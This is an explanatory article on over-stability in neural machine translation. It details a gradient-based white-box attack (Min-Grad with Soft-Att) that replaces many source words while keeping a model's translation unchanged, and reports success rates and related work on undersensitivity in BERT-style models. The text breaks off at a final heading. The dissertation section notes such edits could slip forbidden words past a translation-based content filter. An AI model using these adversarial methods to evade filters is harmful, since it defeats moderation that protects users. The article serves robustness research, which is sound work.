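# Over-stable translations: why neural machine translation sometimes keeps the same output after heavy edits to the source

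## How a translation model chooses its output, and when an unchanged output is a fault

Neural machine translation is the automatic translation of text by a single neural network that has learned the task from examples. Stahlberg's (2019) survey, *Neural Machine Translation*, describes how it replaced older systems that worked mainly from counts of words and phrases, and how Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon put it into their products. Sometimes such a system produces exactly the same sentence in the other language (the target) after many words in the input sentence (the source) have been replaced or reordered, even though the edited source means something else or nothing at all. This is called over-stability. *Exploring the Robustness of NMT Systems to Nonsensical Inputs* (Chaturvedi, KP and Garain, 2019) presents a search that finds such edits automatically. The effect has at least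 four candidate explanations: the model never learned what the source means, it repairs damaged input, its decoder supplies familiar sentences, or the result is an artifact of the search. Weighing these explanations requires knowing how a model chooses its output and which unchanged outputs are mistakes.

### From sentence pairs to a translation

A translation model learns from source sentences paired with human translations, and the number of pairs varies a good deal. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, trained on 4.2 million English–German pairs, while Chaturvedi and colleagues used 167,888 pairs from TED talks.

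The network works with a fixed list of symbols, but languages keep producing new words. Sennrich and colleagues got round this with subwords, pieces of words that a simple counting procedure picks out. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in the training text, merges that pair into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. In their toy example the text contains only "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Four merges yield the pieces "low" and a word-final "er", and the unseen word "lower" then splits into those two. Common words end up as one piece and rare words as several. The pieces need not make linguistic sense: the vocabulary in the 2019 experiment breaks "undiscovered" into "und", "is" and "covered", so an edit to the source can land in the middle of a word. (Below, "word" loosely covers these pieces too.)

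The encoder, one half of the network, converts each source word into a vector, a list of numbers that also carries information about the surrounding words. The experiments on over-stability mostly concern two designs. A BLSTM processes the sentence one word at a time, in both directions, and keeps a running summary. A Transformer instead uses attention, which computes each word's vector as a weighted mixture of information from all the words in the sentence.

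The other half, the decoder, builds the target sentence from left to right. At each step it combines a weighted mixture of the source vectors with the target words so far, and computes a probability for every word in the target vocabulary. Stahlberg gives the rule that all these models share. For a source $x$ and a target sentence $y$ of $J$ words,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} P(y_j \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}, x).$$

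The probability of a translation is the product of the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the source and on the earlier target words. One of these can influence a prediction much more than the other. For example, after the German words "Meine Damen und" ("Ladies and"), the word "Herren" ("gentlemen") is close to certain almost whatever the source sentence contains.

Training adjusts the network's weights so that the human translations become more probable. In practice this means lowering a loss,

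$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log q(t_i \mid t_{<i}, x),$$

where $t_1, \ldots, t_m$ are the words of a particular translation, $t_{<i}$ stands for the words before the $i$-th, and $q$ is the probability the model gives. The loss is zero if the model gives every word probability 1, and it grows as the probabilities fall. While training, the decoder receives the earlier words of the human translation as its context. In use there is no human translation, so it receives its own earlier words, right or wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, as *Greedy Search with Probabilistic N-gram Matching for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) explains.

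The formula for $L$ can be used to compute the probability of any target sentence $t$, including one the model would not produce. This is called forced scoring. Sennrich (2016), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, used it to test grammar. He took correct German translations, introduced one error into each to make about 97,000 pairs, and checked which version got the higher probability. He also pointed out that comparing two given sentences does not show what the model would write on its own. In one of his examples, a model gave a sentence about the footballer Robert Lewandowski a higher probability with a plural verb ("hatten") than with the correct singular ("hatte"), but its own translation had a different word order and the right verb. Chaturvedi and colleagues also use forced scoring, keeping the original translation fixed and computing its loss as the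 source changes.

A program has to search for a translation using these probabilities because it cannot try every possibility. Stahlberg notes that with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more possible translations of up to twenty words than atoms in the observable universe. Greedy search takes the most probable word at each step without revising earlier choices, so a first word that seemed good can lead to a poor sentence. Beam search, the standard method in practice according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), keeps several partial translations, extends each of them, and retains those with the highest total probability. Chaturvedi and colleagues kept five. Beam search can also miss the most probable sentence, though that sentence is often not the best translation.

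### The same sentence from a different state

The search discards nearly everything the model computed and outputs only a string of words, so quite different sets of probabilities can give the same string.

For some source sentence, a model might give the first word of a two-word translation probability 0.9 and the second word, given the first, 0.8. Ignoring the end-of-sentence marker, the whole translation has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and a loss of about 0.33 (0.105 + 0.223, using natural logarithms). If an edit to the source lowers the two word probabilities to 0.5 and 0.45, the translation's probability falls to 0.225, less than a third of what it was, and its loss rises to about 1.49. But if the next most likely words in the two positions have probabilities 0.3 and 0.25, greedy search still returns the same translation, because both original words are still the top choices.

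Keeping the same top word at every step guarantees an unchanged output only under greedy search. Under beam search, the whole sentence has to remain more probable than the competitors that the search keeps. If the rival first word, at 0.3, has a continuation with probability 0.9, that sentence totals 0.27. This is more than the original output's 0.225, so a beam of two would find the rival sentence and change the output. Before the edit, a sentence starting with any other word could have had a probability of at most 0.1, which was too low to change the output.

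An edit can therefore change every vector and every probability in the model and still leave the translation the same, because the changes may not be enough to make another sentence rank first. Conversely, if two candidate words have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a trivial edit can swap their order and change the output, even though the model's state has hardly changed. To measure how much an edit affected the model, one has to look at the probabilities, for instance by forced scoring.

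Researchers mostly compare outputs that differ somewhat using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences two texts share. It counts matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, combines the four proportions by multiplication, and penalises translations that are too short. Researchers usually use it to compare a system's output with a human translation; Chaturvedi and colleagues' Transformers scored about 29 from English into German and 43 into French. It can also compare two outputs, or a source with its edited version. BLEU does not measure meaning, so changing one word in the middle of a ten-word sentence gives a score of about 66 against the original, whether the new word is a harmless synonym or a "not" that reverses the claim.

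### Faults and legitimate cases

Write $f(s)$ for the translation a system produces from a source $s$. The system is over-stable on two sources $s$ and $s'$ with different meanings when

$$f(s) = f(s') \quad \text{and no single target sentence correctly translates both.}$$

If an edit changes a sentence's meaning but the translation stays the same, that translation must be wrong for at least one of the two sentences. In *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance*, Gupta, He and colleagues test commercial translators on the principle that sentences with different meanings should not share a translation. They allow for an error in the original sentence's translation, the edited sentence's, or both.

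Research on image recognition uses a similar definition. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a small alteration to a correctly labelled picture that changes the true label but not the model's. In their opening example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and overly invariant models still label it 3. The true label comes from an "oracle", in practice a group of people. The altered picture must also have a true label, so it does not count if people would call it a meaningless scribble.

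That last condition matters for translation because many of the edited sentences in the experiments are gibberish. Gibberish has no correct translation, so it trivially meets the second half of the definition above. Whether to count it depends on what a translator should do with nonsense, which no formula can settle. The standard of Tramèr and colleagues would exclude it, but Chaturvedi and colleagues deliberately count it. They expect a different output even for a nonsensical source, because users may lose trust in a system that gives two completely different sentences the same translation.

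The two fields also differ on how large the edit should be. Tramèr and colleagues require small edits, because otherwise any 8 that a model mistakes for a 3 would qualify, and with only ten possible labels such collisions are bound to occur. Chaturvedi and colleagues prefer to replace more words, because the meaning is then more likely to have changed. That is reasonable for translation, where there are so many possible outputs that two unrelated sentences will hardly ever share one by accident.

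Over-sensitivity is the reverse fault, in which an edit changes output that it should not affect. Fadaee and Monz (2020), in *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, made small, grammatical edits to German and English sentences, such as deleting an adverb or raising a number by a few units. A Transformer correctly translated a German sentence saying that the speaker is relieved and very modest. Without the word for "very", the output became "I am easier and modest", which no longer said that the speaker was relieved. Human annotators examined a sample of such sentence pairs and found that the edit changed translation quality in 26% of cases for a recurrent network and 19% for a Transformer.

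These are the same two families of network that show over-stability. One model can be both over-stable and overly sensitive, even within one sentence. The two-word example suggests that the response to an edit depends on how close the candidate translations' scores are. Heavy edits to the source may leave the output unchanged if one candidate is far ahead, but almost any edit can change it if two are nearly tied.

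Often, though, an unchanged output is correct. This is legitimate invariance, and it arises in two ways. First, the edit may keep the meaning. A good translator treats "recieve" as "receive", and "good talk" and "nice talk" may well deserve the same translation. Gupta and colleagues had to filter such synonyms out of their tests, and found that their reference works missed some, such as "confirmed" and "affirmed". Second, the edit may change the meaning in a way the target language does not mark. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the pair "He is playing guitar" and "She plays guitar", which differ in who is playing and in whether it is happening now. In a language without grammatical gender or a continuous tense, one sentence correctly translates both, as "Hän soittaa kitaraa" does in Finnish.

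A count of identical outputs will therefore include some that are not faults. An unchanged output is less likely to be correct when many source words have been replaced, but it still can be, because a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. To identify the faults, someone has to judge what the two sources mean and what the target language can express.

### Where the term comes from

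The contrast between the two faults entered language processing through work on question answering, not translation. Research on images had concentrated on models that were too sensitive to invisible noise. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) argued that language models had the opposite weakness, "overstability". For example, a model may treat "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as equivalent because they share most of their words, although they state different facts. Jia and Liang tested sixteen systems that answer questions about a paragraph. When they added a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it, the average score fell from 75% to 36%. "Overstability" had a slightly different sense there, since the systems' answers changed while the correct answer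 stayed the same. The systems were too stable in that they treated a sentence with the right vocabulary as though it answered the question.

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, gave "over-stability" a meaning closer to the one it has in translation. They separated edits that should not change a chatbot's reply, such as paraphrasing or swapping neighbouring words, from edits that should, such as turning "I want some coffee" into "I don't want some coffee" or "install" into "uninstall". For one model trained on technical-support chats, they measured how well the technical verbs in its replies matched those in the human replies. Negating the input should have lowered this score, because the human replies answered the original message, but it went from 5.94 to 6.06, which was not a significant change. Another model played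 a game in which two programs must find the one entry their databases share. Niu and Bansal concluded that this model ignored everything in its partner's messages except the names of entities.

Image researchers settled on the word "invariance". *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance as "complementary failure modes" of a classifier. Translation researchers adopted the term for over-stability. Chaturvedi and colleagues call their search an invariance-based attack and its findings "undesirable invariances", and Gupta and colleagues use the term "pathological invariance".

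## The experiment that replaced words and kept the translation

In a study posted in August 2019 and revised in February 2020, Chaturvedi and colleagues looked for heavy edits that leave a translation unchanged. Most earlier work on the robustness of translation models had looked for small, harmless edits that ruin a translation. K P, one of the three researchers, had already described the same experiments in a June 2019 master's dissertation, *Adversarial Attack on Neural Machine Translation System*, which includes details that the shorter paper omits. K P also gives a practical reason to care about such edits. If a surveillance system translates everything people post online into one language before deciding what to block, anyone who can insert forbidden words into an innocent sentence without changing its translation can get them past the filter.

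The search is a white-box attack, so it needs the model's internal numbers as well as its output. It starts from a source sentence and the model's own translation of it, then alternates between picking a position in the source and picking a new word to put there. Both steps use forced scoring to keep the loss $L$ of the original translation low.

### Picking the position

The network represents each source word as an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up before the encoder adds any context. For every number in the list, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that number moved slightly. Together these rates form the gradient. Its length, the square root of the sum of the squared rates, measures how sensitive the loss is to the word at that position. The first step, Min-Grad, picks the position with the shortest gradient:

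$$r = \arg\min_{i \notin \text{visited}} \left\lVert \nabla_{e_i} L \right\rVert_2$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th word, and "visited" is the set of positions already tried in the current pass over the sentence. If embeddings had only two numbers, Min-Grad would select a word with gradient (0.3, 0.4) (length 0.5) over one with gradient (3, 4) (length 5).

Min-Grad is based on the idea that a word with little influence on the loss is safe to change. K P calls this a guarantee that the loss will move as little as possible, which is too strong. A gradient describes very small movements, but swapping one word for another is a jump to a different point, so Min-Grad is better treated as a guess about where to look first.

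### Picking the new word

Each model uses one vocabulary for both of its languages, so Chaturvedi and colleagues limit the candidates to entries that also occur as words in the English training text. That leaves 9,723 words for the German experiment and 11,699 for the French one. They then remove the words of the sentence under attack, so the search cannot simply reorder the sentence or restore a word it has replaced.

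The list excludes no other words, so a synonym or another form of the same word can replace the original. It is case-sensitive, so "Things" can replace "things". It even includes "Von", the German for "of", because that word occurs somewhere in the English transcripts.

Trying ten thousand words one by one at every position would be slow. The second step, Soft-Att, instead fills the position with a weighted average of all the candidates' embeddings,

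$$e_r = \sum_{w} p_w \, E(w),$$

where $E(w)$ is the embedding of candidate $w$, and the weights $p_w$ add up to one. At first all the weights are equal, so the position holds a blur of the whole list and no actual word. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights in small steps, each of which lowers the loss a little. If more of "numerous" in the mixture makes the French word "nombreux" more probable, for example, the weight of "numerous" grows. The process stops when one word has held more than 0.9 of the weight for ten steps in a row, or after 1,000 steps in any case. The word with the largest weight then becomes the candidate replacement.

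When a run hits the 1,000-step limit, its weight may still be spread over several words, so the chosen word alone can have a quite different loss from the mixture. The published pseudocode uses the mixture's loss to decide whether to make the replacement, so it can occasionally accept a poor word.

### Sweeps and the rule for accepting a word

The search passes over the sentence up to five times, and each of these sweeps visits every position once. At a position that still has its original word, the new word must bring the loss below a certain bar. At a position that an earlier sweep changed, it must beat the loss of the current sentence. After each replacement the search resets the bar:

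$$\text{bar} = \max(L_{\text{new}},\ L_{\text{original}})$$

The bar starts at 100, so high that the first replacement always goes through.

Suppose the original translation has a loss of 2.0. The first replacement raises the loss to 3.1, and the bar drops from 100 to 3.1. At the next position, the best candidate would give 3.6, so the old word stays. The best candidates at the next two positions give 2.7 and then 1.6, so the search accepts both. The bar drops only to 2.0 because it never falls below the original loss. A later candidate that gives 1.9 is therefore acceptable, although it is worse than the 1.6 already reached. Chaturvedi and colleagues chose this floor to allow more replacements. The search ends early if a whole sweep changes nothing.

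In this example, a loss of 1.6 on the edited source means the model gives its translation a probability of about 0.20, compared with 0.14 for the original sentence. The procedure allows an edited source to make the old translation more probable than the original source did.

The model translates the edited sentence only after the loop has finished, and the attack succeeds if beam search returns exactly the original translation. A low loss makes this likely but does not ensure it.

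### The models and the baselines

Chaturvedi and colleagues attacked four models, a BLSTM and a Transformer each for English to German and English to French. Measured against human translations, the BLSTMs scored 26.33 BLEU in German and 39.32 in French, a few points below the Transformers. The French models were trained on 192,304 sentence pairs from TED talks, slightly more than the German ones. Sennrich and colleagues had used more than twenty times as much data four years earlier. Most words appear in few contexts in such a small training set, so the results may not carry over to larger systems.

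The test used 500 sentences drawn at random from the TED test set. Three comparison runs replaced Min-Grad with a random order of positions, Soft-Att with an older method called HotFlip, or both.

HotFlip comes from research on over-sensitivity. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, changed single letters to make a text classifier go wrong. With "mood" altered to "mooP", a news item about Soweto moved from the category World, at 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, at 95%. To find such changes cheaply, they treated each input symbol as a row of slots, with a 1 in the slot for the symbol present and a 0 in all the others. A single gradient calculation gives a slope for every slot. The estimated effect on the loss $J$ of replacing symbol $a$ with symbol $b$ is then just a difference between two slopes:

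$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

Ebrahimi, Rao and their co-authors tried to increase the loss as much as possible, whereas an attacker who wants to preserve a translation tries to minimize it.

HotFlip's estimate is fast but rough. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) applied HotFlip to translation models that read letters and compared its estimates with the true changes in loss on German test sentences. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean the estimates ranked every change correctly. The estimate may well be worse for whole words, since two words' embeddings can be far apart. Soft-Att recomputes the loss up to 1,000 times for a single position, so some of its advantage over HotFlip comes from extra computation.

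### How often the translation survived

In the table, "kept" is the success rate, the share of the 500 edited sentences whose translation stayed exactly the same. "Replaced" is the average share of positions that the search changed.

| Model | Method | German: kept | German: replaced | French: kept | French: replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM | random + HotFlip | 25.4% | 23% | 28.2% | 21% |
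| BLSTM | Min-Grad + HotFlip | 31.8% | 22% | 40.2% | 19% |
| BLSTM | random + Soft-Att | 61.2% | 58% | 64.6% | 62% |
| BLSTM | Min-Grad + Soft-Att | 67.8% | 58% | 70.8% | 61% |
| Transformer | random + HotFlip | 35.0% | 26% | 40.6% | 24% |
| Transformer | Min-Grad + HotFlip | 45.0% | 26% | 44.0% | 23% |
| Transformer | random + Soft-Att | 50.2% | 40% | 59.0% | 37% |
| Transformer | Min-Grad + Soft-Att | 61.6% | 41% | 64.8% | 36% |

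With the full method, the Transformer kept its translation for more than 60% of sentences, although the search had changed about 40% of positions. The BLSTM kept its translation for more than two thirds of sentences, with around 60% of positions changed.

Most of the gain comes from how the search chooses words. On the German BLSTM, switching from HotFlip to Soft-Att more than doubled both the success rate and the number of replacements, even though more replacements should have made success harder. Using Min-Grad instead of a random order added 3 to 12 percentage points. With 500 sentences, a success rate near 60% has a sampling margin of about four points either way, so the smallest of these gains could be chance.

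The order matters even though every sweep visits every position, probably because the first replacement is accepted automatically. In a random order, that replacement can remove a crucial word, which the search can never bring back.

All four methods use gradients to choose their words. Nobody ran the experiment with words picked at random, so the table doesn't show how often these models keep the same translation after random replacements.

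Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that the Transformer is more robust than the BLSTM, because Soft-Att made fewer replacements on it and succeeded less often. But the ranking depends on the search method, and HotFlip reverses it. With similar numbers of replacements, HotFlip left the German translation unchanged for 45.0% of sentences on the Transformer and 31.8% on the BLSTM.

The "replaced" columns average over all 500 sentences, including those where the translation changed, so "61.6% kept, 41% replaced" would be very misleading if most successes had only one or two edits. K P also reports the averages for the successes alone, and they are hardly different: 43% in German and 37% in French for the Transformer, and 58% and 62% for the BLSTM. But individual successes on the German Transformer range from 5% to 92% of positions replaced, so a few of them amount to a single changed word in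 a long sentence.

### Reading the edited sentences

The paper's opening example is the English sentence "Not a single body should remain undiscovered or unidentified." The search turned it into "unaware topic single body should remain undsubmitted covered Within uniunclear fied surely". The German Transformer translated both as "Kein einziger Körper sollte unbehandelt oder geklärt bleiben."

Six of the fourteen pieces have changed, including the full stop. "Single", "body", "should" and "remain" are still in the source, and as expected, their German equivalents are still in the output. But the German also still opens with "Kein" ("no"), even though "Not" has gone from the source. The search also preserved a mistranslation, because even before the edits the German read that no body should remain "untreated or clarified".

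Two of the six edits fall inside split words. The search replaced the middle piece of "undiscovered" with "submitted" and the middle piece of "unidentified" with "unclear". "Undsubmitted" is not an English word, and nobody could say how it should be translated into German. It still counts as a replacement, just like a clean swap of one noun for another.

A second example looks much less damning. "So the whole is literally more than the sum of its parts" became "Small the whole is bucks more than number sum Von His parts rank", and the Transformer kept the translation "Das Ganze ist mehr als die Summe seiner Teile." Nearly half the positions changed again, but "bucks" replaced "literally", which the model had already left out of its translation. "Von" is German for "of", and changing "its" to "His" makes no difference because "seiner" can mean either. A German speaker would probably guess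 the saying from the edited string too.

The search can even copy part of the translation back into the source. The French BLSTM translated "one of these ten-foot domes" with the height converted to "3 mètres", and the search then changed "ten-foot" in the source to "3 foot". Soft-Att scores words by how well they support the French sentence, which contained a 3.

Soft-Att favours replacements that keep the translation probable, and near-synonyms do that well. The dissertation's examples include "illness" for "disease", "Secondly" for "Second" and "Malaria" for "malaria". The supplementary material of *Ignorance is Bliss*, the 2022 follow-up on defences, has others, such as "8 hour" for "eight hours". K P argued that the chance of producing a paraphrase is negligible because a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries holds few synonyms for any given word, but that argument would hold only if the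 words were drawn at random.

Other cases are plain faults, because the translation is wrong under any reading of the edited English. "I was clearly more nervous than he was" became "adaptations was clearly more nervous label he was", and the French BLSTM still produced "J'étais" ("I was"). In a sentence that began "They look like the stuff", the search replaced "They" with "Hudson" and "stuff" with "ping", but the French Transformer's translation still began with "Ils" ("they"). A single success rate does not distinguish these faults from the saying about the whole and its parts.

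Chaturvedi and colleagues looked for a pattern in the kinds of words the search replaced and found none. The search replaced both common function words and words that carried a sentence's topic. No part of speech stood out, and the new words included names of people and places. They give examples but no counts, so they could have missed a moderate tendency. K P adds that in most cases nothing in the translation reflects the new words.

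### Checking against the other models

Chaturvedi and colleagues knew that the success rate can mislead, because an attack can raise it by changing fewer words, and because it also counts edits that should leave the translation unchanged. They therefore gave each original sentence and its edited version to the three models that the search had not attacked, and used BLEU to compare each model's two outputs.

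In an attack on the German Transformer, if the edit kept the meaning, the French Transformer should also translate the original and edited sentences in much the same way. If German did not mark the difference between the sentences, the German BLSTM should also give two similar translations. An effective attack therefore produces a high BLEU score between the two translations for the attacked model and low scores for the other models.

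For Min-Grad with Soft-Att on the German Transformer, the scores were as follows:

| Pair compared | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Original and edited source | 31.17 |
| German Transformer's two outputs (attacked) | 88.55 |
| French Transformer's two outputs | 31.09 |
| German BLSTM's two outputs | 20.63 |
| French BLSTM's two outputs | 27.43 |

The 88.55 figure covers all 500 sentences, and only 61.6% of the translations were identical, so even where the attack failed, the new translations must have kept much of the original. By contrast, the French Transformer's translations changed about as much as the source sentences had.

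A composite score rolls these numbers into one. For an attack method $M$ and $n$ models, of which the first is under attack,

$$e(M) = \frac{b_{\text{src}} + (100 - b_1) + b_2 + \cdots + b_n}{n+1},$$

where $b_{\text{src}}$ is the BLEU score between the two sources, and $b_1$ to $b_n$ are the scores between each model's two outputs. Lower is better for the attacker. With four models, the German Transformer gives

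$$\frac{31.17 + 11.45 + 31.09 + 20.63 + 27.43}{5} = 24.35.$$

The French Transformer scored almost the same, at 24.26, and the BLSTMs scored lower, at 16.97 for German and 13.57 for French. When HotFlip chose the words, every score was near 40 or above, so Soft-Att's advantage holds up well on this measure. Min-Grad produces more exact matches than the random order, but it adds next to nothing on this measure, which the paper prefers. The random order scored slightly better in five of the eight comparisons, including all four with HotFlip.

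The other models' low scores firmly support the conclusion that edits which leave one model's translation unchanged seldom do the same for another model. All the models were trained on similar talks, and K P worried that some bias in that material might make them produce a familiar sentence whatever the input. If so, the French Transformer should also have kept its translation, but on the whole it did not.

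The check is weaker evidence that the meaning changed. Fadaee and Monz's far gentler edits led to major differences in 18% of a recurrent network's translations and 13% of a Transformer's, according to *Researchers Explore Surprising Behavior of Neural Machine Translation*, an article on the translation-industry news site Slator. A model could easily mistranslate a garbled sentence full of synonyms if the search had not tuned the sentence for that model. The scores are also averages over 500 sentences, so they cannot be used to identify which of the successes are faults.

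Chaturvedi and colleagues take their results to mean that the models fail to capture what the source means. That conclusion holds only if the edits changed the meaning, and the study includes no human ratings to check this. Ebrahimi and colleagues did use human ratings in the HotFlip study, to check that their edits preserved meaning. They had crowd workers classify 600 news items, half of them with altered letters, and median accuracy dropped only from 87.49% to 85.71%, so the edits had rarely changed the meaning. A similar test with the edited TED sentences would have shown how many of the 61.6% were faults.

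An earlier experiment in the dissertation partly makes up for this, because its edits are simple enough for readers to judge. K P trained one-directional recurrent models on 29,000 image captions per language pair and replaced one word in each test sentence. This time the list of candidates left out words whose embeddings were close to the original word's, which removes many synonyms. Min-Grad with Soft-Att kept the translation for 58.6% of sentences in German, 62.2% in French and 56.7% in Czech, compared with 5 or 6% for HotFlip alone. In one case, "microscope" was replaced with "bumper" in "a man in a lab coat is looking through a microscope", but the French translation still mentioned a microscope. In another, a man sitting at a "bus buffet" was still at a bus stop in French. The filter is not perfect, since "gambling volleyball" arguably deserves the same German translation as "playing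 volleyball". The models were also tiny, the captions were formulaic, and changing one word is a much smaller edit than changing two in five. But most of the edited sentences are readable and have a clear new meaning, so the unchanged translations are wrong.

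## The view that the model has not learned what the source means

Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude from their edits that translation systems with high BLEU scores still do not capture the meaning of the source sentence. They expect a system that understands the source to produce a different translation when changes to several content words alter the meaning, but the attacked models often kept the same one. On this view, the models' BLEU scores must come from capturing something less than the source's meaning, perhaps a few words per sentence that are usually enough to predict the translation.

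The 2019 success rates are not enough to support this conclusion, because some of the edits preserved the meaning. Studies of other language tasks support it more strongly, because researchers destroyed more of the input and checked what was left.

### Input reduction

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted words instead of replacing them. They used three tasks with two inputs each. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by picking out text from a paragraph. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. They shortened one input, the question or the second sentence, and left the other unchanged.

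Their method, input reduction, measures the importance of a word $x_i$ by how much probability the model's answer $y$ loses without it:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $f$ is the model's probability and $x_{-i}$ is the input with that word deleted. The procedure deletes an unimportant word, recomputes, and continues for as long as the answer stays exactly the same. (It estimates importance from gradients to save time, and uses beam search to find the shortest version.)

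The models kept their predictions on very short inputs, which averaged 2.3 words in SQuAD and VQA and 1.5 in SNLI. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still answered "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People did much worse with the reduced questions. On 200 SQuAD questions that the model had answered correctly, crowd workers scored 81 out of 100 with the full question and 32 with the reduced one. On VQA, their accuracy fell from 76% to 41%.

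Another example is more telling than the reduction to "did". A paragraph says where each of two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it nobody can tell which team the question is about, but the model gave the same answer with about the same confidence.

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, tested a VQA model of the same design. When they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy. It kept 44% with no question at all, so most of that accuracy came from the pictures. In a second test, they replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun such as "childhood" or "copyrights". The model gave the same answer as before to 75.6% of the questions it had originally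 got right.

### Undersensitivity in reading comprehension

A sceptic could say that no answer to "Did" is wrong, because it is not a question. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) avoided this objection by turning questions into other questions. They attacked BERT, a Transformer that learns from a large body of general text before it trains on a particular task. Their main dataset was SQuAD2.0, which includes questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer, so the model had learned to reply that there is no answer.

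The search swaps words for others of the same part of speech, or names for other names of the same type. An edited question $x'$ counts as a success only if

$$P(\hat{y} \mid x') > P(\hat{y} \mid x),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer to the original question $x$. This is stricter than asking for an unchanged output. For example, BERT gave the correct answer, San Mateo, a probability of 98% for "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" With "Robert Oppenheimer" in place of "Fort Caroline", it gave San Mateo 99%.

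Name swaps succeeded on 54.7% of questions, and part-of-speech swaps on as many as 95%. Welbl and colleagues read 100 successes of each kind and judged that 84% of the name swaps and 51% of the part-of-speech swaps were well-formed questions that needed a different answer or had none. The name swaps therefore exposed a real fault in the model on about 46% of questions (84% of 54.7%). The 2019 translation study has no comparable figure.

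The fault also seems to be more common where comprehension is weaker. BERT gave exactly the right answer to 73.0% of all questions, but only to 56.4% of those on which the attack succeeded. Name swaps succeeded against RoBERTa, a better-performing relative of BERT, on 34.5% of questions. The test itself may explain part of the first difference, because the vulnerable questions started from a lower average probability (73%, compared with 84% for the others), which left more room for an increase.

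### Excessive invariance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, proposed a cause for this kind of failure in image classifiers. The usual training loss rewards a model for predicting the right answer, so the model can rely on any features that suffice for the prediction, and the loss does not penalize it for ignoring the others.

Suppose an English–French training set has only two kinds of sentence, "a man in a lab looks through a microscope" and "a man in a field looks through a telescope". The last French word is either "microscope" or "télescope", and the source has two cues to which one it should be. Let $A$ be +1 for "lab" and −1 for "field", and let $B$ be +1 for "microscope" and −1 for "telescope". A very simple model gives the French word "microscope" the probability

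$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(aA + bB)}},$$

where the weights $a$ and $b$ set how much it relies on each cue. The cues always agree in training, so the loss on every sentence is $\log(1 + e^{-(a+b)})$, which depends only on the sum of the weights.

| What the model uses | $a$ | $b$ | Training loss | Probability of "microscope" for "a man in a lab looks through a telescope" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place only | 6 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.998 |
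| Both | 3 | 3 | 0.0025 | 0.5 |
| Instrument only | 0 | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |

Training does not distinguish between these models, and neither does a test set with the same two kinds of sentence. But the first model does not rely on the word for the instrument, so its translation of the lab sentence stays the same when "microscope" is changed to "telescope". K P's caption model behaved similarly when it kept a microscope in the French after "microscope" had been changed to "bumper", although nobody has shown that "lab coat" was its cue.

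If both weights start at zero, ordinary training raises them together and ends in the middle row. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how a lopsided model can arise instead. When a network learns one cue faster, the loss falls, and the gradient for learning the other cue shrinks. In the example, the gradient on $b$ has size $1/(1+e^{a+b})$. It starts at 0.5 but falls to 0.0025, about 200 times smaller, if $a$ reaches 6 while $b$ is still near zero.

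Jacobsen and colleagues measured the effect with handwritten digits. They added a single pixel to each training image, and its position indicated the digit, so a network could classify the image without using the digit's shape. A standard network made no errors in training, but when they removed the pixel it got 74% of images wrong, although the digits were still legible. In another test, a background texture indicated the digit during training. When they then assigned the textures at random, the error rate was 88%, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

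They explain this using mutual information, $I$, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For a network that discards nothing, they split the internal values into a part $z_s$ that the classifier reads and a remainder $z_n$. What the image $x$ reveals about the label $y$ is then

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s).$$

Training increases the first term. Once $z_s$ encodes the giveaway pixel, that term is at its maximum and the second is zero, because the digit's shape adds nothing to what the pixel already reveals. From then on, training does not push $z_s$ to encode the shape.

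Real text is less regular than this. If one sentence in a thousand put a telescope in the lab, the place-only model would have a loss of 6.0 on that sentence, more than twice its combined loss on the other 999 (2.5). A model therefore learns to use the second cue if its training set contains such exceptions. The TED models learned from fewer than 200,000 sentence pairs, so many of their cues may always have appeared together.

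### Failure on nonsense and failure on sense

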